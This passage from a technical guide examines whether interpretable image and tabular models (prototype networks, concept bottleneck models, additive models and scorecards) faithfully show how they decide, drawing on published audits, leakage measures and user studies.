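2. The network measures the distance between every cell and each of its 2,000 prototypes, which are lists of the same length.
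3. For each prototype, it keeps the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

A prototype begins as a list of numbers with no picture attached. Late in training, the procedure replaces that list with the closest one the model has computed for any part of a training photo of the right species. That part of the photo becomes the picture users see.

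The similarity score is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a close match and approaches zero as the distance grows. The clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.95 against the right prototype and 1.45 against the Brewer's sparrow, so the squared distances were about 0.02 and 0.31.

The display accurately shows only the arithmetic after the encoder. The encoder determines which pieces of photos get similar lists of numbers, while the reader judges by eye whether the pieces look alike. The two can differ, but they often agree. For instance, Chen and colleagues show a prototype whose closest matches in the whole dataset were all heads of black-footed albatrosses.

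The display can also mislead about where the network found a match. ProtoPNet stretches its 7 by 7 map of scores over the photo and draws a rectangle around the top 5 per cent. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a case in which the high-scoring area was irrelevant background, but the rectangle also included part of the foreground, so a reader would naturally assume that the high scores came from the foreground.

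### Noise and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) made the first direct challenge in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argued that the display makes sense only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They tested each direction with an experiment on ProtoPNet.

In the first, they added noise too faint for a person to see to photos that the network had classified correctly. The network still classified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. They tested 200 photos on each of two versions of the network and counted a success if they could move any of the five strongest matches to another part of the photo. They succeeded with 99.5 per cent of the photos on one version and 93 per cent on the other.

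This proves that a high score doesn't require a visible resemblance, but it is weak evidence about everyday use, because specially designed noise confuses most neural networks and wouldn't turn up in a photo by accident. Training the networks to resist the noise cut the success rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but it also lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment is more worrying because something like it could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their photos as JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. They trained three networks on the mixture. The networks identified 80 to 82 per cent of the birds when the test photos had the same pattern of compression, but only 45 to 50 per cent in the original photos. Similarity scores also dropped sharply. The networks had partly learned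 to recognise compression, but the display of matching heads and wings did not reveal this.

An ordinary black box could have learned the same shortcut, but a hospital might pay extra for a prototype network so that its radiologists could catch shortcuts. Suppose most training images of a disease came from one hospital, whose scanner left a faint trace. The display would put a patch of the new scan beside a patch of an old one, and a radiologist would see two similar lesions. This is a failure of grounding, because the picture stands for a lesion but the score depends partly on the scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues are most concerned about medical images because absurd matches are harder to spot there than in pictures of birds.

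Compressing random photos of every species during training largely fixed the problem. Accuracy was 75 to 78 per cent with or without compression, and the scores became steadier, though not completely stable. This works only for shortcuts the developer already suspects. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

### Recognising birds by car parts

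Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototype pictures instead of the photos. They used ProtoViT, a newer prototype network with a different kind of encoder, a vision transformer. Each prototype can combine up to four small patches, so a perfect match scores 4. They trained the network to recognise the same 200 bird species, then replaced every prototype with the closest match from a collection of car photos and readjusted the final weights. They also tried replacements from bird species outside the 200. The table shows the percentage of test birds each version identified correctly.

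| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny (the smallest) | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

One of the altered models identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by matching the bird's eye to a car headlight, a match that scored 3.23 out of 4. Another match paired the blue feathers of a lazuli bunting with blue parts of a car.

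A vendor therefore can't use high accuracy as evidence that its prototypes are good reasons. The first model in the table was as accurate with car prototypes as with prototypes of unfamiliar birds, and only 1.5 points less accurate than with its original prototypes.

The experiment doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were misleading. The encoder had still learned from birds, and Baniecki and Biecek chose the car patches whose lists of numbers were closest to the originals, so the calculation changed much less than the pictures did. Distances to 2,000 reference points can be enough to tell bird species apart even when the points are car patches, just as distances to a few lighthouses can fix a ship's position whatever the lighthouses look like. This is especially so after someone has readjusted the weights. The smallest model still lost 6.7 points, which suggests that this has limits.

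A buyer would notice cars in a bird classifier's explanations, but patches from the wrong birds would be much harder to notice, and so might patches from the wrong disease. Baniecki and Biecek showed that people can deliberately manipulate the reasons a prototype network displays, so a plausible display is not evidence that a model is safe.

### A safeguard that didn't work

In PIP-Net, another prototype network, each prototype is one channel of the encoder's output, so there are no stored patches to replace. The developers illustrate each prototype with image patches that activate it strongly. They train the network to assign two altered copies of the same patch to the same prototype, to bring its measure of similarity closer to a person's. The network uses only positive weights, so a prototype can never count against a diagnosis, only for it.

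PIP-Net's developers reported that it could recognise unfamiliar images and decline to classify them. This would be valuable in a hospital, where someone might upload the wrong kind of scan. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net models on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then tested them on photographs of birds. The models treated about 65 per cent of the birds as familiar and never abstained. Using more favourable thresholds than the developers had proposed didn't solve the problem.

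The original result may still hold for the models and images the developers tested. But a hospital needs the safeguard to work on the product it buys, and it could test the product on bird photos beforehand.

### Can people spot the wrong answers?

A flawed display might still help people catch mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants. It used explanations from two methods that highlight important areas of an image, from ProtoPNet, and from ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

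In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one about 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25. These are the study's headline figures and don't show how ProtoPNet did by itself. Kim and colleagues also asked people to judge how well the prototype networks' prototypes matched patches of the photo, and the answers differed from the networks' similarity scores.

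Participants still liked the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 per cent more accurate before they would switch to it. A vendor could truthfully report that users prefer to have its explanations, even if the explanations barely help them find errors.

The study may underestimate what an expert could do. Kim and colleagues hid the species names and chose participants who weren't bird experts, so that people would have to rely on the explanations. They also simplified the displays. ProtoTree can take up to ten decisions to reach an answer, which overwhelmed people in a pilot, so participants made only the last two. For ProtoPNet, they left out most of the technical details and focused on the matching patches. Davoodi and colleagues object that participants couldn't see the similarity values the network uses, and that people interpret fine-grained rating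 scales differently. They prefer to show people two prototypes and ask which is better.

Radiologists who saw the complete display would have the scores and their own medical knowledge, so they might do much better than Kim and colleagues' participants. A vendor that claims they do should test it on radiologists.

### Three networks compared

An examiner might hope that at least one prototype network avoids these problems. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, which lets several classes share a prototype. They used four sets of images, two of animals plus the usual birds and cars. Their 22 measures fall into five groups, which ask whether:

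- the highlighted area includes all the pixels that matter;
- the prototypes stay stable when the image gets slightly brighter, noisier or more blurred;
- different prototypes respond to different things;
- each prototype keeps to one part of the object and avoids the background;
- the model uses few enough prototypes for a person to follow.

PIP-Net did best overall, and Schlinge and colleagues call it the most interpretable of the three. It was the most accurate on all four image sets and the most stable under small changes. The table shows some of the results for birds.

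| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Prototypes in the model | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes active in an average photo | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |

The last row counts every prototype that scores at least a tenth as high as the strongest one. This overstates how many prototypes a reader must check for a single species, because most of the weights are zero. In ProtoPNet, only about 14 prototypes on average count towards each species' total. But a reader who wants to know why one species scored higher than the other 199 would need many more, and a display of the top five or ten matches leaves most of them out.

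The ranking also depends on the images. On one of the animal sets, ProtoPool had about 3 active prototypes per photo, compared with PIP-Net's 71.

Although PIP-Net came first, its prototypes were not well grounded. All three networks did badly on consistency, which measures whether a prototype keeps landing on the same part of the bird, and PIP-Net was only slightly better than the others. A prototype might seem to mean "wing" in one photo and cover several other parts in the next, so a few good examples would mislead a buyer. Chen and colleagues had suggested deleting ProtoPNet's background prototypes after training, but in this comparison doing so hardly changed how much the remaining prototypes overlapped with the background.

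These figures don't show each network at its best. For a fair comparison, Schlinge and colleagues gave all three the same 7 by 7 grid, although PIP-Net's developers had used a finer 28 by 28 grid. On birds and cars, accuracy was roughly 5 to 10 per cent below what the networks' developers had reported. Only the bird photos came with labelled parts, so the consistency result covers only birds. None of the measures involved people using the displays.

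### Displays that add up

Developers can also respond by changing the encoder so that a reader can trace its calculations too, as B-cos networks do. An ordinary neural network layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and usually sets negative results to zero. A B-cos layer has no constants, and it scales each result by how closely the input lines up with the weights. For any particular image x, the whole network then reduces to one weighted sum of the pixels, W(x)x, so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the score.

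Readers learn little from a list of pixels, so *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adds concepts. It rewrites the numbers at a chosen layer of a B-cos network as a combination of a few concepts from a learned library of 8,192 or 16,384. The remaining layers receive only the rewritten version, so nothing can bypass the concepts. The concepts' contributions add up to the score, and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3 percentage points below that of the B-cos networks it was built from.

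This guarantee of faithfulness is much stronger than ProtoPNet's because it covers the encoder. But contributions that add up to the output don't necessarily show how much each input matters. If a model multiplies two inputs, 3 and 4, to get 12, a display could credit all 12 to the first input, all 12 to the second, or 6 to each, and every version would add up. FaCT's division isn't arbitrary like this, because it comes from the network's own weights, but those weights change with the image. Removing the yellow concept might therefore lower the school bus score by much more or less than 4.3 per cent.

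Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this in FaCT by deleting concepts in order of their stated contributions. The scores fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by other methods, which is good evidence that the contributions identify what matters. In the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after they deleted just a few concepts. Those concepts were active in every image, perhaps because they represent an average of all images. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers left them in place, but a reader may struggle to say what a concept means if it is active in every image.

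The sum also doesn't show what any concept means. FaCT illustrates each concept with the images that activate it most strongly, and the reader has to guess what they have in common, much as with a prototype. One model misclassified a basketball photo as volleyball, and the researchers traced the error to concepts that supported both answers. They described two of these as "person with shirt" and "limbs". When they used an automatic labelling tool and picked the best of its top three suggestions for each concept, the labels were "rugby" and "flexible". The concepts contribute the same amount to the score under either set of labels, but a reader would draw different conclusions from the explanation.

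In a study with 38 volunteers, people rated FaCT's concepts as more interpretable than the individual channels of a B-cos network, though they gave some concepts low scores. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation isn't necessarily interpretable. The volunteers only rated the concepts and didn't have to predict an output or find an error. Kim and colleagues' participants also liked explanations that gave them little help with errors.

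Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment would be a good test of FaCT's grounding. If the network learned to recognise compressed photos, FaCT would have to show a concept contributing to the score, but that concept's example images might all look like ordinary feathers.

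## Do concept bottleneck models decide by the concepts they name?

Readers of a FaCT model's explanation must guess what each concept means, but the developer of a concept bottleneck model names the concepts before training. The model scores each concept, and a final step, often just a weighted sum, turns the scores into a label. This design doesn't guarantee that readers can inspect the concepts behind a decision, or that correcting a wrong concept will improve the decision, though a vendor can promise both. Researchers who tested such models found that much of the models' accuracy often comes from information the concept names don't express.

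### Two ways to fail

The final step may use something other than the concept scores shown to the reader. A popular variant, the concept embedding model, does this by design. It represents each concept as a list of numbers and uses those lists in the final step, but the reader sees only one score per concept, such as "curved beak: 0.9". The scores therefore don't faithfully explain how the model reached its decision.

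Even when the final step uses only the concept scores, those scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose an X-ray model scores "bone spur" at 0.81 in mild arthritis and 0.84 in severe arthritis. A radiologist would read both as "probably a bone spur", but the final step can use the difference to tell the two grades apart. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) described this kind of leakage and warned that it can make the final step harder to interpret. Grounding also fails when a score responds to the wrong part of the image. In the same year, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used post-hoc heat maps to show that scores for features such as leg colour depended on the whole bird.

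*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training a component to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other information.

### What the bird labels can support

The most detailed audit is *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026). It examines CUB, the standard test for these models, which contains 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. For each photo, one online worker recorded which of 312 features the bird had. Koh and colleagues later cut the list to 112 features and gave all photos of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote. Most research on concept bottleneck models uses these voted labels.

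The voted labels agree with the workers' labels for individual photos only about 82 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent when counting only labels the workers were sure of. A voted label may give the colour of legs that are out of the frame, or omit plumage that only a minority of the species has. Yet models trained on the voted labels match them about 95 per cent of the time. Workers' mistakes explain some of the 18 per cent disagreement, so a model that reported only visible features might beat 82 per cent. But the easiest way to reach 95 per cent is to recognise the species first, so high "concept accuracy" on this test counts more against the vendor's claim than for it.

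Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well several kinds of classifier could identify a species from the concepts alone, giving them the workers' labels for each photo but not the photo itself. The best classifier was right 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. Concept bottleneck models trained on the voted labels are right more than 70 per cent of the time.

That gap doesn't prove that the models decide by something other than the named concepts. The workers made errors, and a yes-or-no label can't record how curved a beak is, which a model could legitimately use. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37 per cent as a rough reference, not an upper limit.

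### Recovering the answer from the scores

The auditors tested whether a concept embedding model and a plain concept bottleneck model bypass their scores. For each model, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from the visible scores alone. If the probe does much worse than the model, the model must be using something the reader can't see.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on the scores | Probe on scores rounded to yes or no |
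|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, per-photo labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Plain model, per-photo labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding model, voted labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Plain model, voted labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

With per-photo labels, about 15 points of the embedding model's accuracy came from information outside the displayed scores. The same kind of probe reached 68.6 per cent when it could use the model's internal lists, so a weak probe doesn't explain the gap. Rounding the scores lowered accuracy by another 13 points, so their exact values also carried information about the species, as in the bone spur example.

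The plain model nearly passes this test. Its gap is 1 point with per-photo labels. The gap is 3.6 points with voted labels, but that may only reflect a difference in how the auditors trained the probe and the model. But the model's scores supported 57 per cent accuracy, about 20 points more than the workers' labels did. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that this model decides from its concept scores, and the buyer would still not know what the scores measure.

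### Limiting each score to a patch

To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that predicted species using only the concept scores. In an ordinary image network, each score can depend on most or all of the photo. A probe on such scores identified 72 per cent of the birds. When they switched to a network that computes each score from a 33-pixel-wide patch of a 224-pixel-wide photo, the figure fell to 43 per cent. With patches 17 and 9 pixels wide, it fell to 32 and 16 per cent.

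Some of that loss is legitimate, because nobody can judge a bird's overall shape from a small patch. Concept accuracy fell from 95.8 to 90.4 per cent with the 33-pixel patches. Changing the network may also have altered more than the patch size, so the auditors don't treat the 29-point drop as an exact measure of leakage. All these models used the voted labels. With per-photo labels, the 33-pixel version supported only 25 per cent, so the two results fall on either side of the 37.5 per cent reference.

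How a developer trains the model matters too. When the auditors trained the patch-based model to predict species and concepts together, the concept scores revealed more about the species, and the probe's accuracy rose from 43 to 55 per cent. But the scores described the bird less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90 to 71 per cent.

Patches also let researchers check where a score came from. After training on the voted labels, the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the right place for 80 per cent of head concepts but only 18 per cent of body concepts. The head is usually the best clue to the species, and so to all of its shared labels, including belly colour. With per-photo labels, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts, though tail and leg concepts stayed below 10 per cent. Restricting a model to small patches therefore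 doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones.

### Blurring the evidence

In their last test, the auditors blurred the body part that a concept names and recorded the change in the concept's score. In the embedding model, where scores run from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so a reader would have seen a different species with almost the same concept scores.

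A blurred patch is unusual, so some of those changes may have been caused by the blur rather than the missing feature. The display still fails to explain the answer, because whatever changed the answer barely affected the scores.

The patch-based model's scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with 0.034, because the two models used different networks, image crops and scales. The patch-based scores responded to local evidence, but often to the wrong evidence. They dropped by 0.755 when the auditors blurred head parts and by 0.135 when they blurred other parts.

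### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two leakage scores. The concepts-task score asks how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. For a concept i, in the version that later benchmarks use, it is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the predicted concept ĉᵢ or the true concept cᵢ. If knowing whether a patient has a bone spur removes 20 per cent of the uncertainty about the arthritis grade, but the model's bone spur score removes 30 per cent, the leakage is 0.1. The interconcept score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It would detect if the model's wing colour score gave more information about the tail than the true wing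 colour does.

A model can have a low leakage score without deciding by its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM's concept scores leak almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A buyer therefore needs the probe test as well as the leakage score.

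The problem also occurs outside bird images. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUB and two other image collections. In one of them, PartImageNet, 40 concepts have to distinguish 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts is right only about 12 per cent of the time. Models that pass on yes-or-no concepts scored 9 to 10 per cent, while those that pass on graded scores or richer representations scored 71 to 75, close to the 77 of a black box. All six predicted the concepts with 98 or 99 per cent accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy on concepts and 75 per cent on the task, even though the named concepts could account for very little of the 75.

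Yes-or-no concepts solve only part of the problem, and they reduce accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues point out that, with the voted labels, the pattern of yeses and noes can itself identify the species.

Alshami and colleagues also measured grounding, using heat maps to estimate how much of the evidence for each concept lay inside the part it names. One heat map method gave 26 to 40 per cent for birds and about 6 or 7 per cent for a collection with many small parts. These figures are less reliable than the accuracy results because heat maps are post-hoc explanations and different methods can give different results. For the embedding model on birds, estimates ranged from 29 to 68 per cent depending on the method.

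### Adding concepts to a finished model

Labelling concepts is expensive, so some developers add a layer of concept scores and a new final step to a trained image network that they otherwise leave unchanged. Researchers call the result a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. It differs from a post-hoc explanation because the new final step makes the decision from the scores. The developer learns how to score the concepts from a separate collection of labelled images, or gets another AI model to supply the labels.

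In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random mixtures of the network's internal numbers. With enough of these meaningless mixtures, the model became nearly as accurate as the original network. On a collection of everyday photos, real concept lists did only slightly better than random lists of the same length.

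The final step can recover what it needs from enough random mixtures of the network's internal numbers, just as someone who knows five different weighted averages of a pupil's five exam marks can usually work out the marks. The internal numbers also tend to be correlated, so the final step may need far fewer mixtures than there are numbers. High accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the concepts are real.

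For a more direct test, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, where the correct rule for getting from concepts to answers is known. They replaced the model's learned final step with that rule, which should give correct answers if the model's concepts, such as "striped", match what is in the image.

| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with the learned final step | Accuracy with the correct rule |
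|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on images from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels on very different images | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from the AI model CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the AI model Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3 per cent. The last row is probably an extreme case, since Grounding DINO was trained on natural photos and performed poorly on shapes against white backgrounds. But the first column of results shows no sign of a problem in any row.

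Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of scores faithful if it recovers the true concepts in the images the model will be used on, which is close to what grounding means here. They propose two measures for cases where no correct rule is available. The first uses a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the images in the task. The easier they are to tell apart, the less well the concepts are likely to transfer. On the artificial images, this measure had a correlation of over 0.9 with the real errors. A buyer could use it without labelling any concepts.

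The second measure checks whether mistakes in the labels follow a pattern. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, which is why the 25 per cent of random errors did so little damage. But if a labelling model reports a boat whenever there is water, the "boat" score will end up detecting water. This measure needs true labels to compare with, and it isn't enough on its own for choosing a labelling model. Grounding DINO's mistakes had the weakest pattern of the three labelling models tested, but its concepts did worst with the correct rule.

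### Is some leakage harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that a useful model often has to leak, because developers rarely list every concept that matters. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a strict model was right 47.6 per cent of the time. A hybrid with 500 extra unlabelled numbers was right 73.3 per cent of the time. It predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model did, and it still improved when the researcher corrected those predictions.

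The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the strict model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra numbers supply what the concepts leave out, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes.

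This is a good argument for building hybrids, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign. But they want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. A vendor selling a hybrid can truthfully tell a buyer that "these 22 concepts explain part of the decision," but not that "the decision depends only on these 22 concepts," however well the hybrid works.

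The claim that corrections still help is also weaker than it looked. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a correction can make a model's predictions much worse even if the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting the two conditions. The final step learns to combine the concept scores, including their usual errors, with the extra numbers. When an expert corrects a score, the extra numbers stay the same, so the final step may receive a combination that never appeared in training.

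An expert will rarely correct every concept, so Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, with 512 random orders of correction for each. They had trained the models to do well once every concept was correct. In 91.2 per cent of the orders, the average error was higher at some step than with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for such steps cut this share to 51.4 per cent and barely affected accuracy.

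The 91.2 per cent makes the problem look worse than it is, because the count includes any rise in error above a hundred-millionth of a unit, according to *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026). The average worst rise was 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. But an average over many photos can hide a large error on one, which matters because a doctor corrects one patient's scan at a time.

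Lai and colleagues also show why a vendor shouldn't report only that corrections do little harm. A model whose output never changes when a user corrects it would score perfectly on that measure. The researchers compared two ways of training models on breast ultrasound images, one of which focuses on the worst outcomes of a correction. That method reduced the harm from corrections, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced the benefit by more.

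### Concepts that a reader can check

Developers are trying several ways to fix these problems. One method, described in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), penalises leakage during training. Adding it to one existing type of model cut leakage by 74 per cent on one dataset and 46 per cent on another, and lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. The concept predictions improved on one dataset and got slightly worse on the other.

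*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) restricts the model's structure instead. Its model for judging lung nodules in CT scans divides 384 internal channels into six groups, one for each feature that radiologists rate, and computes the malignancy score only from the six concept probabilities. This guarantees what the score can depend on, which addresses faithfulness. The paper says the guarantee doesn't cover plausibility, so a radiologist could still find that a concept makes no sense.

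*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that grounds its concepts in stored pictures, called prototypes. The model splits each image into parts and matches each part to a prototype. A table lists each prototype's concepts, and the part gets the concepts of the prototype it matches. For example, "brown hair" means that some part of the image looks like a prototype listed under brown hair. A reader can check the table for mistakes before anyone uses the model.

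The table can also be edited. Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately trained a model on wrong labels for handwritten digits, then corrected the bad entries in the table, which raised accuracy from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. The method was about as accurate as a plain concept bottleneck model on birds (63.4 against 63.6 per cent) and a point worse on celebrity faces.

This improves on a bare score, but the table can't show everything, and larger tables take longer to check. A neural network still matches each image part to a stored picture, so Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with noise and compression would be worth repeating here. For the birds, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photo as a single part, so a reader who finds "curved beak" beside a picture of an entire bird can confirm that the beak is curved but can't tell whether the match depended on it.

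### From birds to patients and job applicants

The percentages from CUB don't carry over to other products. A hospital's model may have two possible answers instead of 200, and its concepts may come much closer to determining the answer. Its labels may also be far better. For the ultrasound study, two specialists labelled each image independently without knowing the diagnosis, and a more senior reader settled their disagreements. A model trained on labels like these should be less likely to infer a feature from the overall diagnosis.

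Even good labels don't stop a model from bypassing its concepts. In the bird audit, the embedding model got about 15 points of its accuracy from outside its named concepts with per-photo labels, and only 7 with voted labels. A hospital can run the probe and blurring tests on its own scans, with radiologists marking where each sign appears, and should trust those results over results from birds.

None of these studies tested hiring software. The closest comparison may be an experiment with emails, because its concepts were also matters of judgment. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked people to spot fraudulent emails with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". People were right 76 per cent of the time alone, 81 per cent when they saw the model's answer, and 83 per cent when they also saw its concepts,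 whether or not they could change them. The 2-point gap between seeing only the answer and also seeing the concepts could easily be chance. But the concepts did help when the model was wrong. People who saw them but couldn't change them correctly judged 68 per cent of those emails, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer.

Bogani and colleagues also ran a study with two species of sparrow, for a total of 705 participants. Across both studies, the concepts helped more than the model's answer alone only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively changed them. If a hiring model scored "leadership" from a video interview, people probably could not easily identify that concept. The training labels would also come from recruiters' opinions, so the model could learn to reward an accent or a confident manner that those recruiters happened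 to like. Recruiters who doubted a leadership score would have no equivalent of the X-ray that a radiologist can recheck for a bone spur.

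## Can scorecards, additive models and small trees be accepted on sight?

Scorecards, additive models and small decision trees have no hidden paths of the kind found in some concept bottleneck models, because the displayed terms are the whole calculation. Some additive models use a small neural network to learn each curve, but each network has only one input, so a graph shows everything it does. An examiner can verify faithfulness in an afternoon by recalculating a sample of the vendor's outputs from the printed terms. This check doesn't establish grounding or usefulness, or show that the displayed reasons are the only ones the data support.

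### Equally good models with different reasons

Suppose a lender's data contain two inputs, a and b, that are always equal, perhaps because two departments record the same debt. Three vendors each offer a formula for the risk score.

| Formula | What a reader would conclude | Score when a and b are 10 | Score when a is 10 and b is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Only a matters | 20 | 20 |
| a + b | Both matter equally | 20 | 22 |
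| 5a − 3b | a raises the risk and b lowers it | 20 | 14 |

The formulas give identical scores for every applicant in the data, so testing their accuracy on those data cannot distinguish them. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) explain the general reason in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*. Since a − b is always zero, a developer can add any multiple of it to a formula without changing the output. For example, 2a + 3(a − b) gives 5a − 3b. An applicant who is told that b counted in their favour has been given an accurate description of the formula, but the developer's choice of that formula was arbitrary. The choice affects applicants' scores when the two departments' records diverge, as in the last column.

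Many real inputs move together without being identical. In an additive model, one input's curve can then rise while another's falls to cancel it, so neither graph shows its input's overall effect. Statisticians call this concurvity. Siems and colleagues trained additive models on artificial data in which the answer depended only on the first of two inputs. When the inputs were identical, the models used both. A training penalty on correlated curves made the models rely on just one input, but an arbitrary one. When the inputs were strongly but not perfectly correlated, the penalised models relied on the correct one more often.

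Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, doubt that such a penalty reveals which inputs actually drive the answer. In one of their simulations, the answer depended directly on three inputs. A model using those three had an average error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with a related input that had no direct effect gave an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. They suggest giving experts several good models to compare instead of one.

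Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tried nine ways of fitting additive models to ten real datasets. The average accuracy of the four best methods differed by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, but their graphs often disagreed. On data covering 6,172 defendants in Florida, one model showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong effect, yet they ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 74.5 and 74.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

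The model with almost no race effect came from a method that always selects the most informative input next, so it makes little use of race once correlated inputs have supplied the same information. Its vendor could truthfully say that race adds almost nothing to the score, and a buyer could wrongly conclude that the model treats racial groups alike. Such models also tended to be less accurate for small groups. On census income data, the prediction error was 5 per cent higher overall than with a method that takes every input in turn, but 19 per cent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Chang and colleagues therefore recommend methods that spread the effect over more inputs, though this gives the reader more graphs to check.

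Decision trees have the same problem, because each branch splits on only one input. If a and b are equal, the tree can split on either, and a small change in the training data can alter the first branch and everything below it.

*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops the theory needed to put error bars on each curve of a popular additive model. The error bars show how much a curve might change with a new sample, but not how much it might change with a different training method. To find that out, an examiner can ask the vendor to retrain the model in several ways and report which terms keep the same direction of effect.

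### Inputs that nobody can read

A formula is only as readable as the numbers that go into it. Suppose a lender adds a sixth line to the five-line scorecard, "identity risk, from a data company: 1 point per 20". An applicant with a single late payment has 9 points and would have passed, but an identity risk of 40 raises the total to 11 and the lender refuses. The applicant can see which line changed the decision but doesn't know what to dispute. The examiner could replace everyone's identity risk with the average and count how many decisions change. If one in three changes, the vendor shouldn't call the scorecard interpretable without also explaining the data company's score.

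Ordinary labels can also mislead. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91 per cent of the patients and never between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as 0. The graph labelled "heart rate" therefore partly showed whether someone had thought the rate worth recording.

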